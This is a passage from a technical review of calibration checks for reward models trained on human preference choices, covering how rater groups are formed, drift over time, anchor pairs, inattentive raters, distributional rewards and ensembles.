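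We can avoid the flaw by grouping the pairs with one set of raters and testing the model against another. In MultiPref, one expert and one ordinary rater could decide whether a pair counts as agreed or split, and the other two could supply the choices for the test. If every true rate is 80%, the second two raters pick the favourite 80% of the time in both groups, so the perfect model passes. If the true rates are 95% for some pairs and 60% for others, they pick it 82% of the time where the first two agreed and 66% where they split. A model that predicted 77.5% for every pair would then be about 5 points too low in the first group and 12 points too high in the second.

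Another solution is to group pairs by predicted disagreement, which depends only on the text. Zhang and colleagues used their model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and 8 had ambiguous requests. A calibration check on prompts selected this way would be valid, as long as the raters who supply the choices had no part in training the model that selects the prompts.

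### Value groups based on reasons or chosen responses

Groups based on raters' stated reasons have the same flaw, because a reason often reveals the choice. Parappan and Henao also tested MC-STL on ValuePrism, a collection of judgements about moral situations, such as putting an injured animal out of its misery. Each judgement comes with a reason, and in their example, "right to life" and "right to not suffer" accompany opposite verdicts. The reason nearly determines the verdict, so no model given only the situation can be calibrated within groups of reasons.

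The researchers measured how much of the disagreement about each item disappeared once they knew the value group. Grouping reasons about rights removed 97% of the disagreement, and grouping reasons about duties removed 85%. In DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety judgements, grouping raters by gender removed only 2%. The high figures partly reflect small numbers. If two opposing judgements fall into different groups, neither group has any disagreement left, even if the grouping is random.

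The reasons raters give for their choices can help explain a disagreement or let a user choose whose perspective a model should take. For a calibration check, though, a rater's values should come from a questionnaire completed beforehand or from reasons the rater gave for other pairs.

The HH-RLHF groups are less exposed to this problem. Obi and colleagues ran their classifier on both the chosen and the rejected conversations and found almost the same mix of values in each. "Wisdom/Knowledge" made up 33.8% of the chosen conversations and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and "Justice & Rights" made up 1.8% of each. This is unsurprising because the two conversations in a pair are usually identical up to the last response. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which may have excluded that response in long conversations.

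However, equal totals don't prove that the labels match within each pair. If each pair's group comes from its chosen response, then whenever the two responses have different labels, the group given to MC-STL identifies the winner. If that happened in 10% of pairs and the model learned to exploit it, accuracy on those pairs could rise from 60% to 100%. This would add 4 points overall, which is MC-STL's entire lead over the model without value groups in the earlier version of the paper (64% against 60% on all test pairs). Labelling each pair from its prompt alone and repeating the test would rule this out.

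## Checks over time

Grouping choices by month avoids the flaw in grouping them by agreement or stated reasons, because a choice can't affect the date it was made. Reward models don't usually receive the date, so they can't account for changes in people's preferences between the same two responses. Here, drift means any change over time in the gap between predictions and choices.

### Slopes and running sums

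The simplest check is to calculate a calibration slope for each month's held-out pairs, but it needs a lot of data. If the model gives the higher-scoring response an 80% probability of being chosen in every pair, a slope estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.18, so a fall from 1 to 0.8 could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.06. As with individual raters, the slope can miss a change in taste, such as a growing dislike of long responses.

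A running sum of feature-oriented residuals can detect such a change. We sort the held-out choices by date, list the longer response first in each pair, and add up the residuals:

Sₖ = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

If the model's predicted probabilities are right throughout, the running sum of residuals fluctuates around zero. The sum falls if raters begin to choose long responses less often than predicted, and its slope over any stretch is the average residual in that stretch. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) gives an example in which such a plot shows a sudden change in calibration that is hard to see in a reliability diagram.

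For the chance limits we can use Tygert (2022), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, which compares the sum with Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. If the model is right and the choices are independent, the whole path stays within these limits 95% of the time:

±2.24 × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Tygert sorts choices by predicted probability, but the same limits apply to any order that doesn't depend on the choices, including order by date.

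Suppose we have 100 held-out pairs a month for a year. The model gives the longer response an 80% chance in half of each month's pairs and a 20% chance in the other half, so we expect raters to pick the longer response 50 times a month. The outcome of each pair has a variance of 0.16, so the limits are ±2.24 × √(1,200 × 0.16), or ±31.

| Month | Longer response chosen | Month's residuals | Running sum |
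|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 47 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 54 | +4 | +3 |
| 4 | 49 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | 51 | +1 | +3 |
| 6 | 47 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 41 | −9 | −9 |
| 8 | 45 | −5 | −14 |
| 9 | 39 | −11 | −25 |
| 10 | 43 | −7 | −32 |
| 11 | 42 | −8 | −40 |
| 12 | 42 | −8 | −48 |

The sum goes outside its limits in month 10. No single month would have been convincing, because even the largest gap, in month 9, has a z score of −2.75, which is within the Bonferroni threshold of ±2.87 for 12 months.

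The sum would also cross the limits if the model had overrated long responses all year, though in a roughly straight line. To test for a change, we can subtract the year's average residual from every residual. The adjusted sum has to end at zero, so its limits are narrower (±19 here, using 1.36 in place of 2.24). It peaks at +24 at the end of month 6, which is evidence of a change at that time. This adjustment matters most when the training data cover the whole year. A model trained on such data would have learned roughly the average of the old and new rates, so its unadjusted sum would rise to about 24 and fall back to zero without reaching the limit of 31.

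Real choices are not fully independent, because a news event or a fault on the website can affect everyone in the same week. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated a monthly trend in Chatbot Arena votes, and allowing for weekly shocks raised the trend's standard error from 0.07 to 0.18 points. With thousands of choices a week, it is safer to base the limits on how much the weekly sums actually vary.

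### Predicting later choices from earlier ones

We can also train one reward model on choices from the first months and another on the same number of choices sampled from the whole period, then test both on the same pairs from the later months. If the first model has a higher log loss, either people's choices have changed or the later prompts and responses are unfamiliar to it.

Raj ran a test of this kind on the individual rating lines in *PEBS*. Correcting for each rater's use of the scale reduced the error by 8.58% when the held-out ratings were a random sample, and by 7.55% when they were the latest ones. The interval for the second figure, 6.82% to 8.71%, includes the first. Even if the fall is real, it may not be due to drift. Splitting by date also leaves some conversations only in the held-out ratings, and holding out whole conversations reduced the gain too.

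The differences between raters therefore seem fairly stable over PRISM's short span. The result is good evidence that generous raters stay generous. But most of the gain came from offsets, which don't affect choices, so the evidence that tastes also stay the same is weak.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found less stability in people's choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, they asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions within two weeks. They trained a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four tests, the error for the 153 people with the least stable choices grew with the number of choices made since training. A changing pool of people or newer options cannot explain this growth, because each model described one person and the patients' features always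 came from the same distributions.

However, Keswani and colleagues put people in this group partly because models fitted to each person's successive sessions disagreed. The result therefore shows that some people's choices drift within two weeks, but not how common this is.

### Separating four causes

Raters may change their standards, new raters may replace old ones, the instructions may change, or newer models may write the responses. Several of these often happen together. About once a week for five weeks, Bai and colleagues updated the chatbots that raters saw, while the pool of raters was also changing. When they computed Elo scores for some of their simpler chatbots from raters' choices, the scores were closer together than in a similar earlier experiment. Closer scores mean more even votes, so the earlier scores would have had a calibration slope below 1 on the new votes.

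Bai and colleagues attributed the compression mainly to a change in how the chatbots sampled words. They said it might also have come from a different mix of raters, or from raters expecting more because they were now used to better chatbots. Their comparison can't separate these explanations because the responses, the raters and the raters' experience all differed between the two experiments.

Anchor pairs, which are old prompts with two stored responses, can separate the causes of a change in calibration. The developer keeps these pairs out of the training data and mixes them into each month's rating work. The table shows what we would expect from each cause alone.

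| Cause | Same raters judge anchor pairs early and late | Each month's raters judge anchor pairs | Current raters judge old and new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters change their standards | Choices shift, often gradually | Choices shift | Similar residuals |
| The pool of raters changes | No shift | Choices shift | Similar residuals |
| The instructions change | Choices shift on the date of the change | Choices shift on that date | Similar residuals |
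| Newer models write the responses | No shift | No shift | Different residuals |

Something else may change in the same week as the instructions, so the best test gives the new instructions to a random half of the raters and keeps the old ones for the rest. Newer prompts would produce the same pattern as newer responses, and having the newer models answer old prompts shows which is the cause.

### Using anchor pairs

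A changed answer on an anchor pair isn't evidence of drift by itself, because a rater with a steady 80% preference for one response will still pick the other 20% of the time. Keswani and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients in every session, and people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Steady preferences of 80% to 94% would produce about the same rates.

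The same ambiguity affects *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), in which people relabelled texts for techniques of social influence after a long labelling task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They may have learned from the task, or their labels may be noisy.

When raters judge the same anchor pairs twice, we need to count the changes in each direction. Suppose they judge 1,000 pairs twice and change 200 answers, 125 towards the shorter response and 75 towards the longer one. The share choosing the longer response has then fallen by 5 percentage points, with a z score of 3.5. With 80 pairs and the same rates, the changes would split 10 to 6, which could easily be chance.

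In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one of the people labelling phrases called 5.6% of those from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. On 80 hidden repeats, this person changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way. A rise of 4.4 points would add only three or four "annoying" labels among 80, so the repeats are too few to confirm the shift or rule it out.

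Educational testers call the rescoring of old answers trend scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the estimate of drift can be seriously biased if the analysis ignores how the testers selected the old answers. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of choosing the longer response in any pair, and we select 100 pairs in which they chose it. When they judge these pairs again, they will choose the longer response about 60 times. The rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 60%, although the raters haven't changed. A random sample of old pairs avoids this bias.

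The display has to stay the same as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where people compare chatbots. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually. The same 265 texts won 57% of votes that picked a winner when they appeared gradually, but 29% when they appeared at once. If a stored response competes with a new one, raters may therefore reject it because of how it appears. Showing both the same way should remove most of this bias.

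### Harsher verdicts and steadier choices

Few studies have measured drift in people's votes on AI responses. One large exception is the Chatbot Arena study mentioned above, which covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Chen and colleagues used only votes between chatbots whose versions had not changed. For the same two chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

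A changing pool of voters can't fully explain this. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points a month. The researchers didn't test a change in instructions, but they examined 56 changes to the voting page. Between those changes, the share still rose by 1.03 points a month. Voters wrote their own prompts, so harder questions could have contributed. However, adjusting for the prompts' recorded features and the conversation's length lowered the main estimate only to 1.57 points.

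A higher standard for an acceptable answer may not affect a reward model trained on choices between two responses, because it works like an offset and cancels when the two are compared. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend, and the 95% interval for the total change over seven months was −1.9 to +1.9 points.

The choices were less steady in 2023. The stronger chatbot's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, although few people voted in those months, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Because the share averages over all the differences between two responses, voters could also have turned against long answers in 2024 without changing how often the stronger chatbot won. The public vote log includes the length of each answer, so researchers could test this with a running sum of length-oriented residuals.

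Other research suggests that tastes do change with exposure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked over a month to chatbots that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. At first, they found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, but this appeal declined with exposure. A reward model trained on first impressions could therefore overrate warmth for long-term users. The study used ratings rather than choices, but a general rise in standards would lower the ratings of both kinds of chatbot, not just the relationship-seeking ones.

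Exposure can also make people more lenient. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. If their opinion of every chatbot rose equally, the rise would also cancel out when they compared two chatbots.

### Drift from newer responses

Newer models can change the calibration slope even if the raters stay the same. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, fitted one Bradley–Terry score per chatbot to 1.8 million Arena votes. The slope was 1.37 times as steep for votes between versions of the same chatbot as for votes between unrelated chatbots. With a slope of 1.37, a 70% prediction should have been 76%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those alone.

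Suppose the slope is 1 for pairs of unrelated chatbots and 1.37 for pairs of versions of the same chatbot, and score differences are similar in both groups. If the share of comparisons between versions rises from 10% to 50%, the overall slope rises from about 1.04 to 1.18, although no rater has changed. We can avoid this false alarm by calculating the slope separately for each kind of pair. Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over to reward models, which score each response instead of giving a chatbot one score for all prompts.

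Better responses can also lower accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses had high scores. Part of this drop is harmless, because two good responses tend to get similar scores and the model predicts a nearly even split. But the training data contained few such pairs, and the differences between good responses may be subtler. When responses improve over time, the calibration slope is therefore a better warning sign than accuracy.

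### Correcting for drift

The right correction for drift depends on its cause. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards can change over time, and gives older choices exponentially less weight in training. If the weight falls by 5% a month, a choice made a year ago counts 54% as much as one made today. Reducing the weight of old choices makes sense if raters have changed their minds. If newer responses are causing the drift, the old choices are still valid, and giving them less weight wastes data.

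We can use anchor pairs to remove the drift that all pairs share. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 chatbots, whose "both are bad" votes were rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. They took each chatbot's results and subtracted the monthly changes measured on pairs without it, which cut the average trend to 0.19 points. For a reward model, we could subtract each month's average residual on anchor pairs from the average on new pairs, with the longer response first in both sets. Any remaining trend would suggest that the newer prompts or responses were the cause.

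## Other explanations, and how to test for them

When a check finds a gap in one group's choices, hidden context is only one possible cause. To conclude that it is the actual cause, we need three premises:

1. For each prompt and pair of responses, the model's prediction is close to the true share of raters who would choose the first response.
2. Nobody used the choices to form the groups.
3. The gap is too large to be chance.

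If all three hold, people in different groups choose differently when given the same input, so something outside the input must affect their choices. This is the contrapositive of the earlier result about calibration in every group. "Close" has to mean that the prediction error is smaller than the gap. If predictions can be off by 10 points, a gap of 8 points is no evidence of hidden context.

The last two premises are fairly easy to check. We can find out how the groups were defined and reject any that depend on raters' agreement or stated reasons. We can also test whether the gap could be due to chance, treating raters rather than choices as the independent units. The premise about predictions is harder to check because most pairs have only one recorded choice.

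### Are the predictions right?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that reward models can fail badly without any hidden context. They labelled pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset with a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, so there were no raters to disagree. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the model was 67.6% accurate on similar new pairs and 57.8% accurate on pairs where the correlation was negative. Raters who mostly saw negatively correlated pairs would look unusual because of the model's errors.

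We can test the predictions if two raters, picked at random from the same pool, have judged each pair. Let p be the prediction, p\* the true rate, and y₁ and y₂ the two choices. The raters choose independently, so the product of their residuals has the expected value

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)] = (p\* − p)²

The product's average over many pairs estimates the model's mean squared error. An average of 0.01 means predictions typically miss the true rate by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs at 70%, the standard error is 0.002, which is small enough to detect a typical miss of 7 points.

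Developers have a reason to label more pairs rather than collect second choices on the same ones. In their work on language models as judges, Li and colleagues predicted preferences better after training on 50,000 pairs with one label each than on 5,000 pairs with ten, although the two training methods also differed. A cheap compromise is to collect a second choice on a random sample of pairs and use it only for testing.

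### A gap with no hidden context

Suppose a model gives the more detailed response an 80% chance in every pair. All raters have the same tastes. They pick the detailed response 60% of the time on medical prompts and 80% of the time on other prompts. If 90% of a rater's prompts are medical, the rater's average residual is

0.9 × (0.6 − 0.8) + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.8) = −0.18

For a rater whose prompts are 10% medical, it is −0.02. After 200 choices each, the two raters' z scores are −6.4 and −0.7, so the first looks like a clear misfit and the second looks typical.

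Temperature scaling makes the example more misleading. If these two raters supplied all the data, the detailed response would have won 70% of the time overall, so scaling would lower every prediction to 70%. Pooled calibration would then be perfect, but the raters' average residuals would be −0.08 and +0.08, so they would seem to have opposite tastes.

Giving both raters the same pairs removes the false difference, and assigning prompts at random removes it on average. If half the prompts are medical, the original model has an expected residual of −0.10 for both raters, and a residual that all raters share suggests model misfit. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative group of people the gold standard.

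If the data already exist, we can use a logistic regression that includes the prompt category:

log-odds of choosing the detailed response = s × d + category effect + rater effect

Here d is the model's score difference and s is a slope. Every pair in the example has the same d, so we fix s at 1. The rater effects are −0.90 and −0.12 without the category effect. Adding the category effect reduces both to zero and gives medical prompts an effect of −0.98.

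The regression can separate the two explanations only because each rater judged some prompts of both kinds. With 200 choices from each rater, the standard error of the difference between the rater effects is 0.37, compared with 0.22 if each had judged equal numbers of both kinds. We would need 2.8 times as many choices to make up for the uneven assignment. If one rater had judged only medical prompts and the other none, no amount of data could separate the explanations. Broad categories can also leave them partly mixed, since a cardiologist's medical prompts may be harder than other people's.

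On sites where people write their own prompts, the same person writes the prompt and chooses between the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of technical detail. To predict how other people would judge those answers, we need some of their judgments in the data.

They tested this requirement on HH-RLHF, using the version with artificial labels for the opposite aim. They gave the models the aim of each choice, helpfulness or harmlessness, as an input, and varied how often it matched the type of prompt. When it always matched in training, all three model designs did well on new matching pairs but were less than 55% accurate on mismatched ones. Accuracy on mismatched pairs improved as the training data included more of them. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the failure, because its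 pairs would also have matched.

### Inattentive raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context broadly enough to include inattention. But a developer may want to exclude careless raters and keep those with unusual tastes, which requires distinguishing the two groups.

Suppose one group of raters picks an 80% favourite only 74% of the time. They may value something different, or they may share the majority's taste and click at random on a fifth of pairs:

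0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

To test whether raters sometimes click at random, we can mix in pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct response against one about the wrong topic. Raters who click at random on a fifth of all pairs will get about 10% of the obvious ones wrong. If they get only 1% wrong, they click at random on about 2% of pairs, which explains 0.6 points of the six-point gap. The obvious pairs should look like ordinary work, or raters may pay attention only to them.

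Random clicking also can't push a rate past 50%, so it can't explain why 30% of raters in the earlier length example pick the longer response only 30% of the time. But hurried raters might pick the shorter response because it takes less time to read, which would look the same as a preference for brevity. Decision times can help distinguish the two, because a rater who decides in five seconds can't have read two long answers.

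### What a passed check can miss

As with experts earlier, a check by gender will pass in the length example if men and women have the same 70/30 mix of rater types. If the mix differs slightly, the check will still probably pass. With 75% of women and 65% of men in the type that prefers longer responses, women pick the longer response 67.5% of the time and men 62.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, we would need about 1,400 independent choices per group. But choices by the same rater are not independent, so at 20 choices per rater we would need about 380 raters per group, who would make about 7,700 choices.

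A check by rater would find the disagreement with far less data. If all raters were alike and each made 20 choices, the share of choices in which a rater picked the longer response would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across raters. In this example, it is 25 points.

### Opposed camps or undecided raters

As the Van Gogh example showed, a prediction of 50% can be correct whether people are split into opposed camps or are each undecided. The table shows what we would see in three such populations if raters judged the same pair twice or could answer "no preference".

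| Population | Two different raters disagree | A rater's second choice differs from the first | "No preference" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps with firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone leans one way or the other, but changeably | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish such populations. The problem also arises when the split is uneven. If A wins 70% of choices, as many as 60% of raters may have no preference, because 40% who firmly prefer A and 60% who choose at random would give the same result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who made each choice, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate the variance across people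 of the reward difference between two responses, even with unlimited data.

Repeated judgements supply the missing information. Let q be a rater's own probability of choosing A, which averages p\* across raters. Two different raters disagree with probability 2p\*(1 − p\*), while one rater's two choices differ with average probability 2(p\* − E[q²]). Subtracting gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = 2(E[q²] − p\*²) = 2 Var(q)

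In the length example, two different raters disagree on 45.5% of pairs, while a rater who judges the same pair twice gives different answers on 35%. The difference is 10.5 points, or 0.105, and half of it is 0.0525, the variance between raters that we calculated earlier. With 500 repeated judgements, each by a different rater, the standard error of the 35% figure is about 2 points, so the difference would be easy to see.

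The calculation assumes that a rater judges the pair afresh the second time. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes undecided raters look firmly opposed to each other. Repeats are therefore best hidden among other pairs and shown some time after the first judgment.

Using several choices by the same rater on different pairs avoids the memory problem, as long as the pairs involve the same taste. In the length example, we first predict that a new rater will pick the longer response 65% of the time. If the rater's first choice is the shorter response, the chance that they belong to the type that prefers shorter responses rises from 30% to 60%, and the predicted chance that they pick the longer response in the next pair falls to 50%. After they pick the shorter response five times in a row, that prediction falls to 30%. If every rater instead had a 65% chance of picking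 the longer response in every pair, earlier choices would not help predict later ones.

Saravanan and colleagues point out that raters may consistently interpret the task in different ways, so even stable disagreement need not be about values. If interpretation is the cause, clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

### Refitting the model

If we suspect that a particular variable explains the miscalibration, we can add it to the model's input and retrain. If we're right, log loss on held-out choices should fall, and the calibration gaps within groups should shrink. We should also retrain with the variable shuffled among raters, because extra inputs can change the loss even when they contain no information.

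Adding the rater's identity can improve the fit without proving that there is hidden context. For the two raters with different shares of medical prompts, after temperature scaling has lowered every prediction to 70%, adding the rater's identity changes the predictions to 62% and 78% and reduces the log loss by 0.015 nats, although the raters choose identically. Adding the prompt category instead reduces the log loss by 0.024 nats, and then adding the rater's identity doesn't reduce it further. We should therefore improve the model's use of the text before testing whether information about the rater helps.

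Where possible, an experiment, such as the random assignment of instructions described earlier, is more convincing than a better model fit. We can't randomly assign people's values, but we can test whether their answers to a questionnaire completed beforehand predict their choices on shared pairs.

### Rewards as distributions

When we have no particular variable in mind, we can fit a model that allows for disagreement of unknown origin. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and

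P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values. To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculated

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

The measure is the share of variation in reward that the text explains. It was tested on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from HH-RLHF, separately and combined.

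| Training data | r², normal version | r², fixed reward values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The combined data correctly had the lowest r² in both versions. But there is no general r² threshold for detecting hidden context, because an r² of 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from a single aim in the other.

The distributions also helped avoid harmful answers. On the jailbreak pairs described earlier, the version with fixed reward values gave the harmful response a higher average reward 32% of the time. Comparing the 1st percentile of each distribution instead, which penalises responses with uncertain rewards, reduced this to 13% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66%. The model had evidently learned that rewards vary more for answers where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

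The variances are hard to interpret, however. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise choices don't determine them. Adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor, changes neither the predictions nor r². But, as with ordinary scores, the constant can also differ between prompts, and this can change r². If Var(μ) and the average σ² are both 1, r² is 0.5. Adding prompt constants with a variance of 2, unrelated to the means, would raise it to 0.75 without changing any predicted choice.

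Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels for each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its reward must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. But in their main experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the variances may not match disagreement among people.

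A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two camps of raters as two peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by generating samples of the reward from random noise. The model's distributions had more distinct peaks for responses on which human ratings disagreed more. But two peaks don't necessarily show that raters are split into two camps. When the model learns from preference pairs, its training target is a fixed positive reward for the chosen response and a negative reward of the same size for the rejected one. A response that wins half its comparisons would therefore have two targets, even if every rater was undecided.

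### Ensembles that match the vote

Another approach is to represent a population with several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the approximate version, the average squared difference between the two shares is at most ε. Pairwise calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because errors on different pairs can't cancel out.

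In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best Bradley–Terry model missed every rate by 14 points. Either of the following ensembles matches all three rates exactly.

| Ranking, best first | Weight in ensemble 1 | Weight in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 50% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 10% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 40% |
| C, B, A | 10% | 0% |

Two populations of raters can have different preferences but the same pairwise win rates. For example, A can beat B 60% of the time, A can beat C 60% and B can beat C 90% in both populations, even though a tenth of the first likes C best and nobody in the second does. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true mix of raters is impossible to recover without rater identities, and aim only for an ensemble that matches the votes.

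They prove that a small ensemble is enough, such as 25 reward models for an ε of 0.01 (a typical error of 10 points). To build an ensemble, they train one model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and readjust the weights after each addition. They tested the method on three datasets of human choices, including MultiPref, and one with simulated votes. On all four, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that always backs one response could achieve.

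That comparison uses a weak baseline. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, a model that always picks one response has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% and have no error. The results therefore show that a few deterministic rankings can reproduce the votes, but not that a single set of probabilities would have failed to. Because each member of the ensemble always picks one response, the ensemble also represents undecided raters as groups that firmly disagree.

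### Training on inferred beliefs

Li, Song and colleagues, whose analysis of pooling appeared earlier, also trained a model to describe the groups behind the choices. For each question, the model lists up to four beliefs, estimates how common each is, and predicts how the people who hold it will choose. Training uses Bayes' rule to estimate which belief produced each observed choice, and rewards each belief's predictions mainly on the choices assigned to it. After training, the model needs only the question as input.

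The researchers compared predicted and actual choices using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The table gives this divergence for the worst-predicted group, using the larger of the two models they trained. It also shows how much of the information in the group label each method used, where 100% would mean that the method captured every difference between the groups. "Best rival" means the best competing result in each column.

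| Dataset | Groups | Worst-group mismatch, best rival | Worst-group mismatch, belief training | Label information used, best rival | Label information used, belief training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political party | 0.046 | 0.028 | 22% | 56% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Country | 0.067 | 0.052 | 10% | 13% |
| DICES | Race | 0.098 | 0.078 | 0.5% | 28% |
| ArtELingo | Language | 0.362 | 0.329 | 1% | 7% |
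| PARA | Photography experience | 0.525 | 0.478 | 1% | 3% |

Belief training did best on the worst-predicted group in every dataset. But part of that gain doesn't come from hidden context, because the pooled predictions improved too. On OpinionQA, the mismatch with everyone's combined answers was 0.020, compared with 0.035 for the best other method. The last two columns are better evidence, since a method that predicts the same choices for every group scores zero on them. By that measure, belief training learned a lot about political parties but little about photographers. All five datasets contain survey answers or ratings, so the results may not carry over to choices between two chatbot responses.

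To check whether the model finds the right groups, the researchers created an image task with simulated raters. Each rater followed one of four rules, always picking the large, the metal, the red or the leftmost object, and carried a label that matched this rule 70% of the time. The model assigned choices to the correct rules almost perfectly. For the rarest rule, which 10% of raters followed, the mismatch was 0.018, compared with 0.36 for a model trained on the labels. This is good evidence that the method can separate groups of raters with fixed preferences when the labels partly indicate who belongs to which group. No simulated rater was ever undecided, so the test doesn't show whether the method can distinguish such groups from indecision.

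With one choice per person, the model generally can't distinguish viewers who are undecided from viewers who are split into firm camps. Li, Song and colleagues prove that every list of beliefs that reproduces the observed combinations of choices and labels gets the same score, apart from a small penalty for each extra belief. Suppose the viewers in the Van Gogh example belong to two firm camps, and the labels are unrelated to the split. A list with one undecided belief fits as well as the correct list of two firm ones, and it scores better because its penalty is smaller. The model can also infer beliefs that the choices don't support. For one landscape painting, it estimated that 37% of viewers held a belief that would mostly lead them to choose sadness, but none of the people who judged the painting had chosen it.
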